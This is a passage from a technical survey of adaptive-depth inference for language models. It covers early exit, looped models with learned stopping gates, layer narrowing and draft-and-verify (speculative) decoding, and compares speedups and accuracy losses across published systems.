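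No model they tested exits that often without a large loss of quality. LayerSkip models come closest on news summaries, where DREX ran 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as full depth, with ROUGE-2 scores no more than 1.4 points lower. On GSM8K, early exit lowered accuracy by up to 33 points, whatever the serving system. Pausing also makes tokens arrive less evenly. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the worst gaps between a user's tokens typically became up to 2.64 times as long. Regrouping cannot help when there are few exits, as in Wei and colleagues' oracle test of Llama3-8B.

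Looped models are easier to batch, because a token on its second pass through the block uses the same weights as one on its fourth. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, regroup tokens after every pass and replace each token that exits with a new one. On an H100 chip, this raised throughput by a factor of 1.32 to 1.53 for Ouro 1.4B, which loops all its layers up to four times. That is 96% to 99% of what they estimate the exits could save. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.30 to 1.37 for Huginn 3.5B, which has half its layers outside the loop, and was highest when the batch was allowed to shrink instead of being refilled.

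Scheduling between passes also causes delays. The processor that assembles batches receives the list of exited tokens only after a pass ends, and the GPU would be idle while the processor prepares the next batch. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore make each exit decision one pass in advance. Their method still runs every layer during prefill, which took 3.7% to 36% of GPU time in their tests. If prefill takes 36% of the time and generation becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole run is only 1/(0.36 + 0.64/1.5) = 1.27 times as fast.

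Looping makes missing cache entries easier to replace, but the replacements can hurt performance. Schwethelm and colleagues report that copying a token's last keys and values into the passes it skipped generally preserves accuracy. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) describes trying to save more memory on Ouro models by keeping only one set of entries per token, from the last pass. Without retraining, performance fell to zero. Using sets from the exit pass also gave poor results, but running only the first two prompt tokens through all four passes brought results close to those at fixed depth. Much of the damage in the exit-pass case evidently came from those two tokens' entries.

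### River-LLM

River-LLM (Shen and Zou, April 2026) fills the cache differently. Shen and Zou estimated a 3.3-fold speedup for Llama 3.2 1B, but it came with a 6% drop in accuracy. That drop is larger than it sounds, because the full model scores only about 33% on GSM8K. The run whose exit layers they plot scored 26%, so it got about a fifth fewer answers right.

The system keeps a second copy of each layer, with the weights compressed from 16 bits to 4. Making the copies takes about a minute and requires no training. A token starts in the original layers. Once the similarity between successive hidden states passes a threshold, the token goes through the compressed copies of all the remaining layers, then the normal unembedding. Each copy writes its keys and values, still at 16 bits, to the same place in the cache as the original layer would have.

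In the example above, the first token would leave the original layers after layer 12 and pass through compressed versions of layers 13 to 32. Every layer would then have an entry for the first token when the second is processed. The entries from the compressed layers would be approximate, but on Llama 3.2 1B their average cosine similarity to the original entries stayed above 0.97.

In River-LLM, every token passes through all the layers, but partway up it switches to compressed (quantised) versions of them. A compressed layer runs 2.4 times as fast as an original one, mainly because it has fewer bytes to read. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's tokens switched after an average of three of the 32 layers, so a token took about as long as 15 original layers (3 + 29/2.4 ≈ 15). Quantising all 32 would reduce this to about 13, so a fully quantised model should be slightly faster than River-LLM if quantisation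 explains the whole speedup.

The paper includes this comparison, and the fully quantised model is indeed faster. These are the GSM8K results, for one request at a time on an NVIDIA A40:

| Model | Original | Fully quantised | River-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2%, 84.5 tokens/s | 25.1%, 195.5 tokens/s | 29.3%, 182.9 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2%, 25.3 tokens/s | 69.8%, 47.5 tokens/s | 74.4%, 45.0 tokens/s |
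| Phi4-mini | 82.1%, 71.4 tokens/s | 75.9%, 136.8 tokens/s | 81.0%, 115.0 tokens/s |
| Ministral3 8B | 84.5%, 34.9 tokens/s | 84.1%, 65.0 tokens/s | 84.3%, 61.8 tokens/s |

Across these four models and three tasks, River-LLM ran 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the originals. The fully quantised model was faster but less accurate than River-LLM in all 12 combinations. So the speed comes from quantisation, and the original layers at the start recover some of the accuracy that quantisation loses.

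River-LLM's accuracy lead over a fully quantised model depends on how good the quantisation is. With AWQ, a better quantisation method, the fully quantised Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2% at 48.1 tokens per second, and River-LLM scored 77.3% at 46.9. The lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.1, which is about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems.

The paper also doesn't show that choosing the switching point separately for each token helps. The obvious control would be a model that always runs its first three layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4. Shen and Zou compare their results on Llama 3.1 8B with those of DP-LLM, a system that varies precision by layer, but DP-LLM's results are for Llama 3 8B and it used fewer bits.

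The timings also cover only single requests, which suit the method best. In a batch, River-LLM switches only when the least settled token passes the threshold, so one token can delay the switch for all the others. Compressed weights also save less time per token when many requests share each read of the weights. With a text of 4,096 tokens and the rarely used original layers moved off the GPU, Llama 3.1 8B needs 7.2 gigabytes of GPU memory with River-LLM, compared with 5.0 when fully quantised and 15.5 for the original model.

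### What a fair speed test needs

FlexiDepth's slowdown and SkipDecode's missed targets show why layer counts are not a reliable measure of running time. For a fair comparison, the full-depth model also has to run on software that people would use to serve it. Da and colleagues compared vSkipper with SGLang, a widely used serving engine, on the same chip, with the same prompts arriving at the same times. They also made both systems generate the same number of tokens for each request, because FlexiDepth and its base model write answers of different lengths, and a model that writes shorter answers would otherwise seem faster.

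The time saved still depends on how busy the system is. vSkipper reduced the average time to a complete answer by 6.6% at 75% of the highest request rate that SGLang could sustain on GSM8K, and by 36.8% at 95% of that rate. The reduction was larger near full capacity because a small saving on each request shortens the queue for all of them. Under overload, vSkipper completed 11.3% more requests per second, which is a better measure of how much hardware it could replace. Nearly all of the gain at 95% came from skipping layers during prefill, not during generation.

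All of these gains came with some loss of quality. In the same tests, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.0% on GSM8K and from 67.9% to 59.5% on BBH. Da and colleagues ran FlexiDepth both in their engine and in ordinary research code, and found no measurable loss from the engine itself, which suggests that the loss comes from skipping layers. A user gets the lower accuracy whatever the cause, and so has to compare these gains with what other methods could achieve for the same loss.

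A smaller model is often the strongest competitor to early exit. In Shen and Zou's tests, the unmodified Phi4-mini, which has about half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, scored 82.1% at 71.4 tokens per second, while River-LLM on the Llama model scored 74.4% at 45.0. Phi4-mini also did better on the other two tasks. Because the two models were trained differently, this is a reason not to use early exit on that Llama model rather than evidence against the technique in general. River-LLM looks better on Phi4-mini, where it scored 81.0% at 115 tokens per second. No other option in the paper is as accurate at that speed, although Shen and Zou did not try the better quantisation method on this model.

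## Can models be trained to answer well at less than full depth?

Ordinary training scores a language model only on the prediction it makes after its last layer. If y is the correct next token and pₙ the full-depth distribution of a model with n layers, the loss is

L = −log pₙ(y).

The training signal reaches earlier layers only through the later ones, so layer 12 changes in whatever way helps layers 13 to n produce a better final prediction. This loss does not reward middle layers for producing hidden states that the unembedding can already decode. When they do produce such states, as in GPT-2, it is a by-product of training the final prediction.

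This loss does little for earlier predictions, as shown by tests on looped models, which run one block of layers several times. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, researchers at Qualcomm ran Nanbeige-4.2-3B through its layers once instead of the usual twice. Its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero. According to *CHASE* (2026), Mamba-2 models that normally loop four times also became much worse at predicting text when they stopped sooner, because training had fitted only the last loop's output to the unembedding.

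### Scoring every exit

The obvious remedy is to add up the losses at several exits:

L = Σ aₖ × (−log pₖ(y)),

where pₖ is the prediction at exit k and the weights aₖ sum to 1. With exits after layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 and weights proportional to depth, the four losses count for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the total. The Depth-Adaptive Transformer, a translation model from 2020, was an early example of training with several exits. CALM's T5 followed the same approach, and EE-LLM, a software system from 2024, extended it to large decoder-only models.

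Such a loss can harm the last layer, because a middle hidden state now has to give a good prediction immediately and also supply what the later layers need. For example, when a model computes how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the middle layers may hold "spider" before the last ones produce "8". A loss at layer 12 penalises that layer's state for not showing "8" yet. This pushes the layer towards the best prediction available at that depth, even if "spider" would be more useful to the later layers.

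Lorenc and colleagues found evidence of this harm in decoder-only models. When they continued training an existing model with CALM's losses, its perplexity rose significantly. A model they trained from scratch with those losses generated text faster than a standard model of the same size but still had higher perplexity.

EE-Tuning (2024) and Balcony (2025) keep a pretrained model's weights fixed and train only the modules they add at the exits, so the full-depth output can't get worse. But the hidden states can't become more predictive either, so any improvement has to come from the added modules.

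### One distribution from several exits

Lorenc and colleagues' N-vium is trained from scratch with exits, but its loss doesn't require every exit to predict every token well. Most of their models have four evenly spaced exits. At each one, a small network called a router reads the hidden state and gives a probability wₖ of stopping there. The last exit always stops, so its w is 1. The probability that a token passes all earlier exits and stops at exit k is

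sₖ = wₖ × (1 − w₁) × … × (1 − wₖ₋₁).

The model's distribution is the average of the exits' predictions, weighted by these probabilities:

p(v) = Σ sₖ × pₖ(v),

and the loss is −log p(y).

Suppose a model has two exits, and the first gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Averaging their losses gives 1.74 bits. If the router stops at the first exit only one time in twenty, the combined probability is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the loss is 0.22 bits. The first exit's poor prediction adds little to the loss because the model rarely uses that exit for this token. In a trained model, each exit on its own had much higher perplexity than the combination, so the routers had learned to divide the tokens among the exits.

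An exit head adapts the hidden state with a small network, then applies the unembedding that all exits share. Routers and adapters increase the parameter count by 3.3% on average, and Lorenc and colleagues widened the standard models in their comparisons to match.

### Exact sampling and postponed layers

To generate a token, the system randomly decides whether to stop at the first exit, using the router's probability. If it stops, it samples from that exit's prediction. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. Suppose the router stops at the first of two exits with probability 0.6, and "fish" has a probability of 0.7 at the first exit and 0.9 at the second. The system then outputs "fish" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78, which is its probability in the combined distribution. The system stops at the first exit 60% of the time, and in those cases it doesn't need to compute the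 second prediction.

Sampling therefore follows exactly the distribution that training optimised, and no confidence threshold needs calibration. The output may still differ from that of a standard model. The shortcut doesn't work for greedy decoding, because finding the top-ranked token of the combination requires the predictions of all the exits.

N-vium postpones the layers above the exit and runs them together with those of a later token, so the cache ends up complete and exact. It does the same total arithmetic as a standard model, but is faster because it reads the upper layers' weights once for several tokens.

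The training loss penalizes the average depth at which tokens stop, with an adjustable weight. During the first 5% of training, another term pushes the routers to use all exits equally, because without it they sent every token to the same exit.

### Speed and quality of N-vium

With a fixed width of 768 and four exits, the results on an A100 chip were:

| Layers | Perplexity, standard model | Perplexity, N-vium | Change in speed |
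|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.99 | 27.63 | −8.3% |
| 12 | 22.99 | 22.29 | +10.9% |
| 24 | 18.90 | 18.21 | +26.8% |
| 36 | 16.88 | 16.25 | +36.4% |
| 48 | 15.94 | 15.18 | +41.6% |

In the shallowest model, the routers and adapters took more time than the exits saved. The largest model, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 11.56, against 11.63 for its standard counterpart, and a reported speedup of 57.9%. Lorenc and colleagues adjusted this model's depth penalty during training to make it as fast as they could without losing quality. They define speedup in one place as a reduction in time per token and in another as a ratio of speeds. Their token rates fit the ratio, so the model was about 1.58 times as fast as its standard counterpart.

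Training takes more arithmetic per token than with a single exit, mainly because every exit scores the whole vocabulary. The increase is about 24% for the 36-layer model in the table and 18% for the 48-layer one. A smaller standard model might be just as fast and could use that extra computation for longer training. Lorenc and colleagues tested this, which makes their evidence stronger than if they had compared N-vium only with a standard model of the same size. A 26-layer standard model with the same speed and total training computation as the 36-layer N-vium had a perplexity of 16.51, compared with N-vium's 16.25. A 33-layer standard model reached 15.50, compared with 15.18 for the 48-layer N-vium. N-vium's advantage is modest, and it needs more memory, with 311 million parameters instead of 233 million in the first comparison.

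The advantage may not last in larger models. With 24 layers, N-vium's perplexity was 15.5% lower than the standard model's at a width of 128, 3.6% lower at 768 and no lower at 1,536. The models are also too small for most tests of knowledge. Even after fine-tuning, N-vium and standard models both scored at chance level on MMLU, though N-vium models with at least 24 layers matched or beat their counterparts on several simpler benchmarks. Lorenc and colleagues timed the models on one request at a time and left batching to future work.

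N-vium's training also failed on an existing model. The experiment added exits after layers 4, 8 and 12 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and fine-tuned all the model's weights. The probability of stopping fell to almost zero at all three exits, so every token ran at full depth. The paper suggests that the pretrained model made good predictions only at the end, so the routers did not learn to use the earlier exits. This was a single short training run, so a longer or different one might work.

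### Skipping blocks and repeating them

Mixture-of-Depths (2024) fixes the amount of computation in advance and learns which tokens receive it. At some layers, a router scores all the tokens, and the layer processes only a fixed share of them, chosen by score. The hidden states of the other tokens pass unchanged to the next layer. This makes the amount of arithmetic predictable, but a difficult text gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length. During generation, the system can't compare a token's score with those of later tokens, which don't exist yet, so it has to approximate the router's choice. Lorenc and colleagues add that the method doesn't guarantee faster generation.

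Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) applies a similar idea to looped models. Its router sets how many times each token passes through a shared block, again within a budget fixed during training.

A looped model is a natural candidate for variable depth because it can exit at the end of each loop. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compares early exit in looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models. The looped models gave better quality for the same computation, even though they could exit at only one, three or seven points, while the ordinary model could exit at any of 15 layers. However, the models were very small, and each was trained with only 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

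Later loops usually help less than earlier ones. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes models that run four layers up to twelve times, and finds that their accuracy roughly follows

accuracy = α × log(D) + β,

where D is the number of layers run, counting repeats. Under this formula, going from one loop to two adds α × log 2. Going from three to four adds α × log(4/3), or 42% as much. Stopping before the last loop should therefore cost less than stopping after the first, but it also saves a smaller share of the computation.

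Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a stopping test that requires no training. After each loop, it compares the new prediction with the previous one and stops when the KL divergence between them falls below a threshold. As with the patience rule, a prediction that has stopped changing can still be wrong. The test also requires computing a prediction after every loop.

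### Ouro's exit gate

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an exit rule together with the model. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers up to four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the models matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

After each loop, a small gate uses the hidden state to compute the probability of stopping there, given that the token hasn't already stopped. The system combines these into the probability of having stopped by that loop, and the token exits once this reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the combined probabilities are 0.1, 0.46 and 0.73. The token exits after loop 2 if the threshold is 0.3, and after loop 3 if it is 0.5.

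Pretraining weights each loop's prediction loss by the gate's probability of stopping at that loop. This weighting alone would move all the probability to the last loop. The last loop predicts slightly better at first, so it gains probability, receives more of the training signal and improves further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading the probability over all four loops.

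In a second stage, they fixed the model's weights and trained only the gate. The target probability of continuing depends on how much the latest loop reduced the loss:

target = σ(50 × (reduction − 0.005)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. If the loop did not help, the reduction counts as zero and the target is σ(−0.25) = 0.44. Zhu and colleagues describe targets near zero as the signal to exit, but with these settings the target can't fall below 0.44. The gate is therefore trained to stop with a probability of at most 0.56 after any one loop, even when further loops would be useless.

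### Two, three or four loops

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* includes a comparison of adaptive stopping with fixed numbers of loops on Ouro. For the loops that a token skipped, the system reused the keys and values from its last one. The smaller model's score is an average over four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The larger one is a version trained to reason at length, with an average over six harder benchmarks:

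| Setting | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 loops for every token | 35.8% | 48.9% |
| 3 loops for every token | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| 4 loops for every token | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.3 | 58.0% (2.63 loops) | 58.5% (2.30 loops) |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.5 | 62.4% (3.21 loops) | 62.0% (3.00 loops) |

Answering a random 63% of prompts with three loops and the rest with two would also average 2.63 loops. By linear interpolation, Ouro-1.4B would then score about 51%, compared with 58% for adaptive stopping. For the larger model at an average of 2.30 loops, the scores are about 53% and 58.5%. Adaptive stopping therefore beats a fixed number of loops at equal average computation when the average is between two and three loops.

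At three loops, adaptive stopping has almost no advantage. The larger model scored 62.0% with adaptive stopping and 61.8% with three loops for every token. Using three loops for every token is simpler to run and scores only 0.3 points below the full four.

The third loop helps much more when the model has to write an answer. On four tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers, Ouro-1.4B averaged 62.9% with two loops and 67.8% with three. On MMLU-Pro, which required generated answers, the third loop raised its score from 16.2% to 43.4%. A developer who chose the number of loops from probability-based tests alone could easily choose too few.

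Ouro's gate varies the depth less than one might expect. Almost no tokens stopped after the first loop, and most stopped at the same depth as the token before them. With a threshold of 0.3, the reasoning models stopped after two loops for nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated ones. Running the remaining tokens for more loops still raised the larger model's score by almost ten points compared with using two loops for every token.

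The Qualcomm researchers attribute this uniformity to the term that spreads the probability over loops, because it applies to every token separately. They propose applying it to the average over a batch instead. A quarter of the tokens could then stop after each of the four loops with near certainty, while the average stayed evenly spread. They report that tokens exited at more varied depths when they tried this on models with 160 million parameters. The limits on the second stage's targets may also contribute to the uniformity, though the paper doesn't test this.

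### A harder comparison

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, are more sceptical. At Apple, they trained looped models from scratch with up to eight loops. The models' gates, which they call halting heads, are much like Ouro's.

The average number of loops a head predicts can greatly overstate the savings. Suppose a head gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for stopping after loops 1 to 4. The average is two loops, but a rule that stops once the total probability reaches 90% runs all four. In one set of models, the heads predicted fewer than four of eight loops on average, but tokens went through 7.6 to 7.9.

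Stopping those tokens sooner made predictions much worse. Training had scored only a weighted average of the hidden states from all loops. Even after all eight loops, decoding the last state instead of the average raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the difference in loss between the smallest and largest models in the study. N-vium doesn't have this problem because it averages probabilities instead of hidden states, so it can sample from one exit without computing the others.

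Scoring the prediction after every loop solved the problem only when combined with a strong penalty on late stopping. Tokens then stopped after about three loops. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained models with random numbers of loops and ran them for exactly three loops. The adaptive models' loss was about 0.02 bits per byte lower than that of these models.

Only part of this lead came from giving more loops to the right tokens. When Wu and colleagues assigned the same numbers of loops to tokens at random, the smallest model lost about two fifths of its lead. When they retrained the comparison model with fewer loops, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size. The adaptive model also did not beat a model trained to run about three loops every time.

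Batching removed most of the remaining benefit of adaptive stopping. When the model processed 32 texts at once, the average token needed about three loops, but the batch had to continue until its last token stopped, which took 4.4 to 4.7 loops. The adaptive model was at most 0.003 bits per byte better than a fixed-depth model running that many loops. In the 370-million-parameter model, adaptive stopping made generation about 1.6 times as fast as running eight loops, while a fixed depth equal to the average number of loops per token would have made it 2.3 times as fast. On Ouro 2.6B, at a threshold that preserved quality, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%. Regrouping tokens after every loop, as Schwethelm and colleagues do, can avoid most of this waiting, but Wu and colleagues did not test that method with replacement tokens.

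The study's negative result depends partly on how little its models gained from looping. At 140 million parameters, a model trained for three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight, so a head could improve little. In Ouro, by contrast, the third loop added 13 to 25 points on generated answers. Loss per byte also averages over many easy tokens, so it may hide effects on the few that determine whether a solution is right. But the Ouro tests don't include a model trained for only two or three loops, which is the baseline that the Apple models failed to beat.

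Wu and colleagues recommend running a model at several fixed depths before training a head, to measure how much the loss falls between the intended average depth and the maximum. Assuming that stopping early can't beat running every loop, this drop is a rough upper limit on what the head can gain, apart from any benefit of training at full depth. For an average of three loops, they estimate a limit of about 0.03 bits per byte for single texts and 0.01 for batches of 32.

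### A released model with a fixed number of loops

Inkling 2 Mini, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for every token, so each token goes through 48 layers. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), each token uses 3.4 billion distinct weights, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. The model doesn't use adaptive stopping, which would save at most 37% of this computation even if every token went through the middle layers only once.

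The company also released a research version with a variable number of loops. In one test, without writing out its reasoning, the model could complete tasks that take people 16 seconds when it used one loop, and 37 seconds when it used three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, the score kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. More loops also helped on long texts, but not on tests of factual knowledge. The best number of loops may therefore depend on the kind of question as well as its difficulty.

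Extra loops do not always extend a model's abilities this far. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied small looped models on artificial reasoning tasks and found that they became unreliable when run well beyond the depths they were trained for, as errors persisted and built up.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens per task, but the firm estimates that it used about 2.8 times less computation. The comparison doesn't show how much looping contributes, because Inkling is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Qwen uses all 27 billion.

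### Using less of every layer

A token can also go through every layer but use only part of each. *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds routers to an existing model. For each token, the routers choose which groups of attention heads and feedforward channels to run. Every layer still computes all its keys and values, so the cache has no missing entries.

They compared this method with SkipGPT, which lets a token skip the whole attention or feedforward part of a layer. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and similar tasks for Llama 3.1-8B, which scores 71.6% when it skips nothing. LoRA tuning trains small additions to the model's weights, so the rest of the model can adapt to the skipping.

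| Target share skipped | What they trained | WIDE | SkipGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Routers only | 70.1% | 51.7% |
| 25% | Routers, then LoRA tuning | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| 50% | Routers only | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| 50% | Routers, then LoRA tuning | 64.8% | 61.6% |

WIDE had a large advantage when the model's weights stayed fixed. After LoRA tuning, its lead fell to about three points at 50% and less than one at 25%. Models evidently tolerate the loss of whole parts much better when they can adapt.

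The gap stayed wider on tasks that require written answers. The unmodified Qwen3-14B averaged 84.8% on tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions. At 50% with LoRA tuning, it averaged 75.3% with WIDE and 68.1% with SkipGPT. With routers alone, the best WIDE result was 71.5%, while SkipGPT scored 8.1%.

The two methods were about equally fast on Llama 3.1-8B when they used the same GPU code. WIDE's best results across models were 1.68 times the normal speed for prefill and 1.55 times for generation, measured on an RTX 5090 with one text of 16,384 tokens. A skipped share of 50% doesn't halve the arithmetic, because attention and feedforward parts count equally toward that share, although the feedforward parts are much larger.

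These results favour narrower layers over skipped ones mainly when a developer wants to cut a lot of computation and can't retrain the model. They don't show whether narrowing layers works better than early exit, because SkipGPT can skip parts anywhere in the network and still run the last layer. WIDE's end-to-end timings also cover only one text at a time. In a batch, different tokens use different groups of heads and channels, and the chip has to read the weights of every group that any token uses.

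## Can early guesses speed up decoding without changing the output?

With early exit, a wrong guess becomes part of the text. Draft-and-verify decoding, also called speculative decoding, uses early guesses only as proposals. A fast drafter guesses several tokens, the full model checks them all in one pass, and the system keeps the guesses before the first mismatch. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) used a small separate model as the drafter, but a model's own early layers can also draft the tokens.

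Suppose the text so far is "Australia's parliament" and the early layers draft "meets in Sydney every". The full model processes the four drafted tokens together, as it would process a prompt. Its top-ranked tokens match "meets" and "in", but after "in" it ranks "Canberra" first. The system keeps "meets in", replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra" and discards "every", because that guess followed "Sydney". One full pass produces the same three tokens that greedy decoding would produce in three passes.

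For a single user, reading the weights takes most of the time, so checking a few tokens takes hardly longer than generating one. The check also computes the keys and values of the accepted tokens at every layer, which avoids the missing-cache problem. Wrong guesses waste drafting time but don't make the output less accurate, and the full pass still produces one token even if every guess is wrong.

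### Sampling with the right probabilities

Under sampling, the full model has no single token to compare a guess with. Let q(v) be the drafter's probability for token v and p(v) the full model's. The drafter samples a token from q, and the system accepts it with probability

min(1, p(v)/q(v)).

If the system rejects the token, it samples a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)) and discards the later guesses.

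In the "fish" example, layer 20 gives "fish" 0.6 and "help" 0.4, and the last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The drafter proposes "fish" 60% of the time, and the system always accepts it. It proposes "help" 40% of the time, and the system accepts a quarter of them, so "help" comes out 10% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, the system rejects "help" and outputs "fish" instead, because "fish" is the only token whose probability the drafter set too low. "Fish" therefore comes out 60% + 30% = 90% of the time, as it would at full depth.

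This works for any drafter. Token v is guessed and accepted with probability q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)), which equals min(p(v), q(v)). The replacement step adds p(v) − min(p(v), q(v)), so the total probability of v is p(v). The chance of accepting a guess is the sum of min(p(v), q(v)) over the vocabulary, or 0.7 in the example. A worse drafter lowers this chance and makes generation slower, but the output probabilities stay the same.

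### How many tokens a cycle produces

Let g be the number of drafted tokens and a the probability that the system accepts a guess once it has accepted all the earlier ones. The full model always supplies one token. A cycle produces at least two tokens with probability a, at least three with probability a², and so on, which gives an average of

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

If drafting one token takes a fraction c of the time of a full pass, a cycle that drafts g tokens takes as long as gc + 1 full passes. The speedup is the average number of tokens produced per cycle divided by gc + 1.

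When a quarter of the layers drafts four tokens, a cycle takes 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2 passes. If a is 0.8, the cycle produces 3.36 tokens, and generation is 1.7 times as fast. If a is 0.6, it produces 2.31 tokens, and generation is only 1.15 times as fast. Drafting two tokens would then be better, producing 1.96 tokens in 1.5 passes, which is 1.31 times as fast as normal. Leviathan and colleagues show that some speedup is possible whenever a is greater than c.

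These figures assume that every guess has the same, independent chance of acceptance and that checking five positions takes no longer than generating one token. They also leave out the unembedding, which the drafter uses for every guess. In Llama-3-8B, eight layers and the unembedding hold about 30% of the weights that a full pass reads. Including the unembedding lowers the two speedups for four guesses to about 1.52 and 1.04.

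A more accurate drafter can give a smaller speedup. On translation with greedy decoding, Leviathan and colleagues made the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL 3.4 times as fast with a 77-million-parameter drafter, whose guesses were accepted 75% of the time. An 800-million-parameter drafter raised the acceptance rate to 82% but made T5-XXL only 1.7 times as fast. The small drafter took about 2% as long per token as a full pass through T5-XXL. Running a quarter of a model's layers takes much longer than that, so the guesses from early layers have to be accurate to compete. Drafting with early layers has the advantage of not needing a second model.

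### LayerSkip

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama models so that their early layers would make better guesses. Layer 16 of the original Llama 2 7B, decoded through the raw unembedding, has a perplexity of 1,900 on Wikipedia, compared with 4.3 at the last layer.

The first change is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. In a model with L layers, numbered from 0, the probability of skipping layer l is

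p_max × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1).

With p_max = 0.1, training never skips the first layer, but it skips a middle layer about 4% of the time and the last layer 10%. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they also raised these rates gradually during training.

The second change is an exit loss, which scores earlier layers' predictions too, as in CALM's training. Scoring every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so for Llama 2 7B the researchers scored every eighth layer, using a different set at each step. After 52 billion more tokens of training, the perplexity at layer 16 fell from 1,900 to 8.1, while the last layer's stayed at 4.3.

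During generation, the first layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them. Every guess exits at the same layer, so the system needs no exit rule. The check reuses the keys, values and exit states from drafting, which reduced the time per token by 5% to 11% in tests on a CPU. Reuse may save less time on a GPU limited by memory bandwidth, because the last drafted token must still pass through the early layers before the model can predict what follows, so the GPU has to read those layers' weights again.

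With greedy decoding on an H100 chip, the results for the retrained Llama 2 models were:

| Model and task | Exit layer | Tokens drafted | Guesses accepted | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, news summaries (CNN/DM) | 8 of 32 | 12 | 68.9% | 1.86× |
| 7B, very short summaries (XSUM) | 8 of 32 | 12 | 54.6% | 1.54× |
| 7B, programming | 8 of 32 | 6 | 67.1% | 1.83× |
| 13B, news summaries (CNN/DM) | 15 of 40 | 12 | 74.5% | 1.81× |
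| 13B, very short summaries (XSUM) | 15 of 40 | 4 | 67.7% | 1.34× |
| 13B, programming | 7 of 40 | 4 | 57.0% | 1.66× |

The acceptance rates must be shares of all drafted tokens, including those the system discards after a mismatch. If a itself were only 0.689, drafting 12 tokens would make generation slower than normal. If 68.9% of the 12 drafted tokens are accepted, each cycle yields about 8.3 accepted guesses, which corresponds to an a of about 0.94. The full model adds one token of its own, so the cycle produces 9.3 tokens in about four passes, for a theoretical speedup of 2.3, compared with a measured speedup of 1.86.

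LayerSkip's highest reported speedup, 2.16 times, comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on only 26 billion tokens. This speedup may not hold for fully trained models. Elhoushi and colleagues found that, without an exit loss, middle layers became much worse at predicting text as training data increased.

In a test on converting spoken-style commands into a structured format, checking the guesses recovered most of the accuracy lost by stopping early. The original 24-layer model took 36 milliseconds per token and got 85.9% of the outputs exactly right. The retrained model took 10 milliseconds when it stopped after layer 6, but got only 62.9% right. When the later layers checked the guesses, it took 18 milliseconds and got 82.9% right. Drafting from layer 12 or 18 gave the same accuracy but smaller speedups. At layer 18, the system accepted 98.9% of the guesses, but generation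 was only 1.24 times as fast because each guess took so long.

The remaining loss of three points comes from retraining, because draft-and-verify decoding preserves the output of the model that does the checking, here the retrained model. The loss from retraining was larger in Llama 3 8B, even with 419 billion tokens of extra training. Its full-depth accuracy fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that this happened because its middle layers had very high initial perplexity, about 110,000 at layer 16. They suggest that for such a model, it may be worth using LayerSkip from the start of pretraining.

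### Drafting without retraining

A model can also draft by skipping some of its middle layers and still running the last ones, so that the guess comes from the final layer, whose output the unembedding was trained to decode. An earlier method, Draft & Verify, tests many combinations of layers in advance and chooses a fixed set to skip. On Llama 2 13B, its speedup was 1.56× on CNN/DM and 1.48× on XSUM. LayerSkip was faster on CNN/DM but slower on XSUM.

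*CLaSp* (2025) describes a method that changes the set of skipped layers as the text develops. After each check, the system already has the last accepted token's true hidden state at every layer. A search goes through the layers in order and considers running or skipping each one. For every possible number of skips, it keeps the option whose hidden state is closer to the true one by cosine similarity. The model then drafts the next tokens without the skipped layers.

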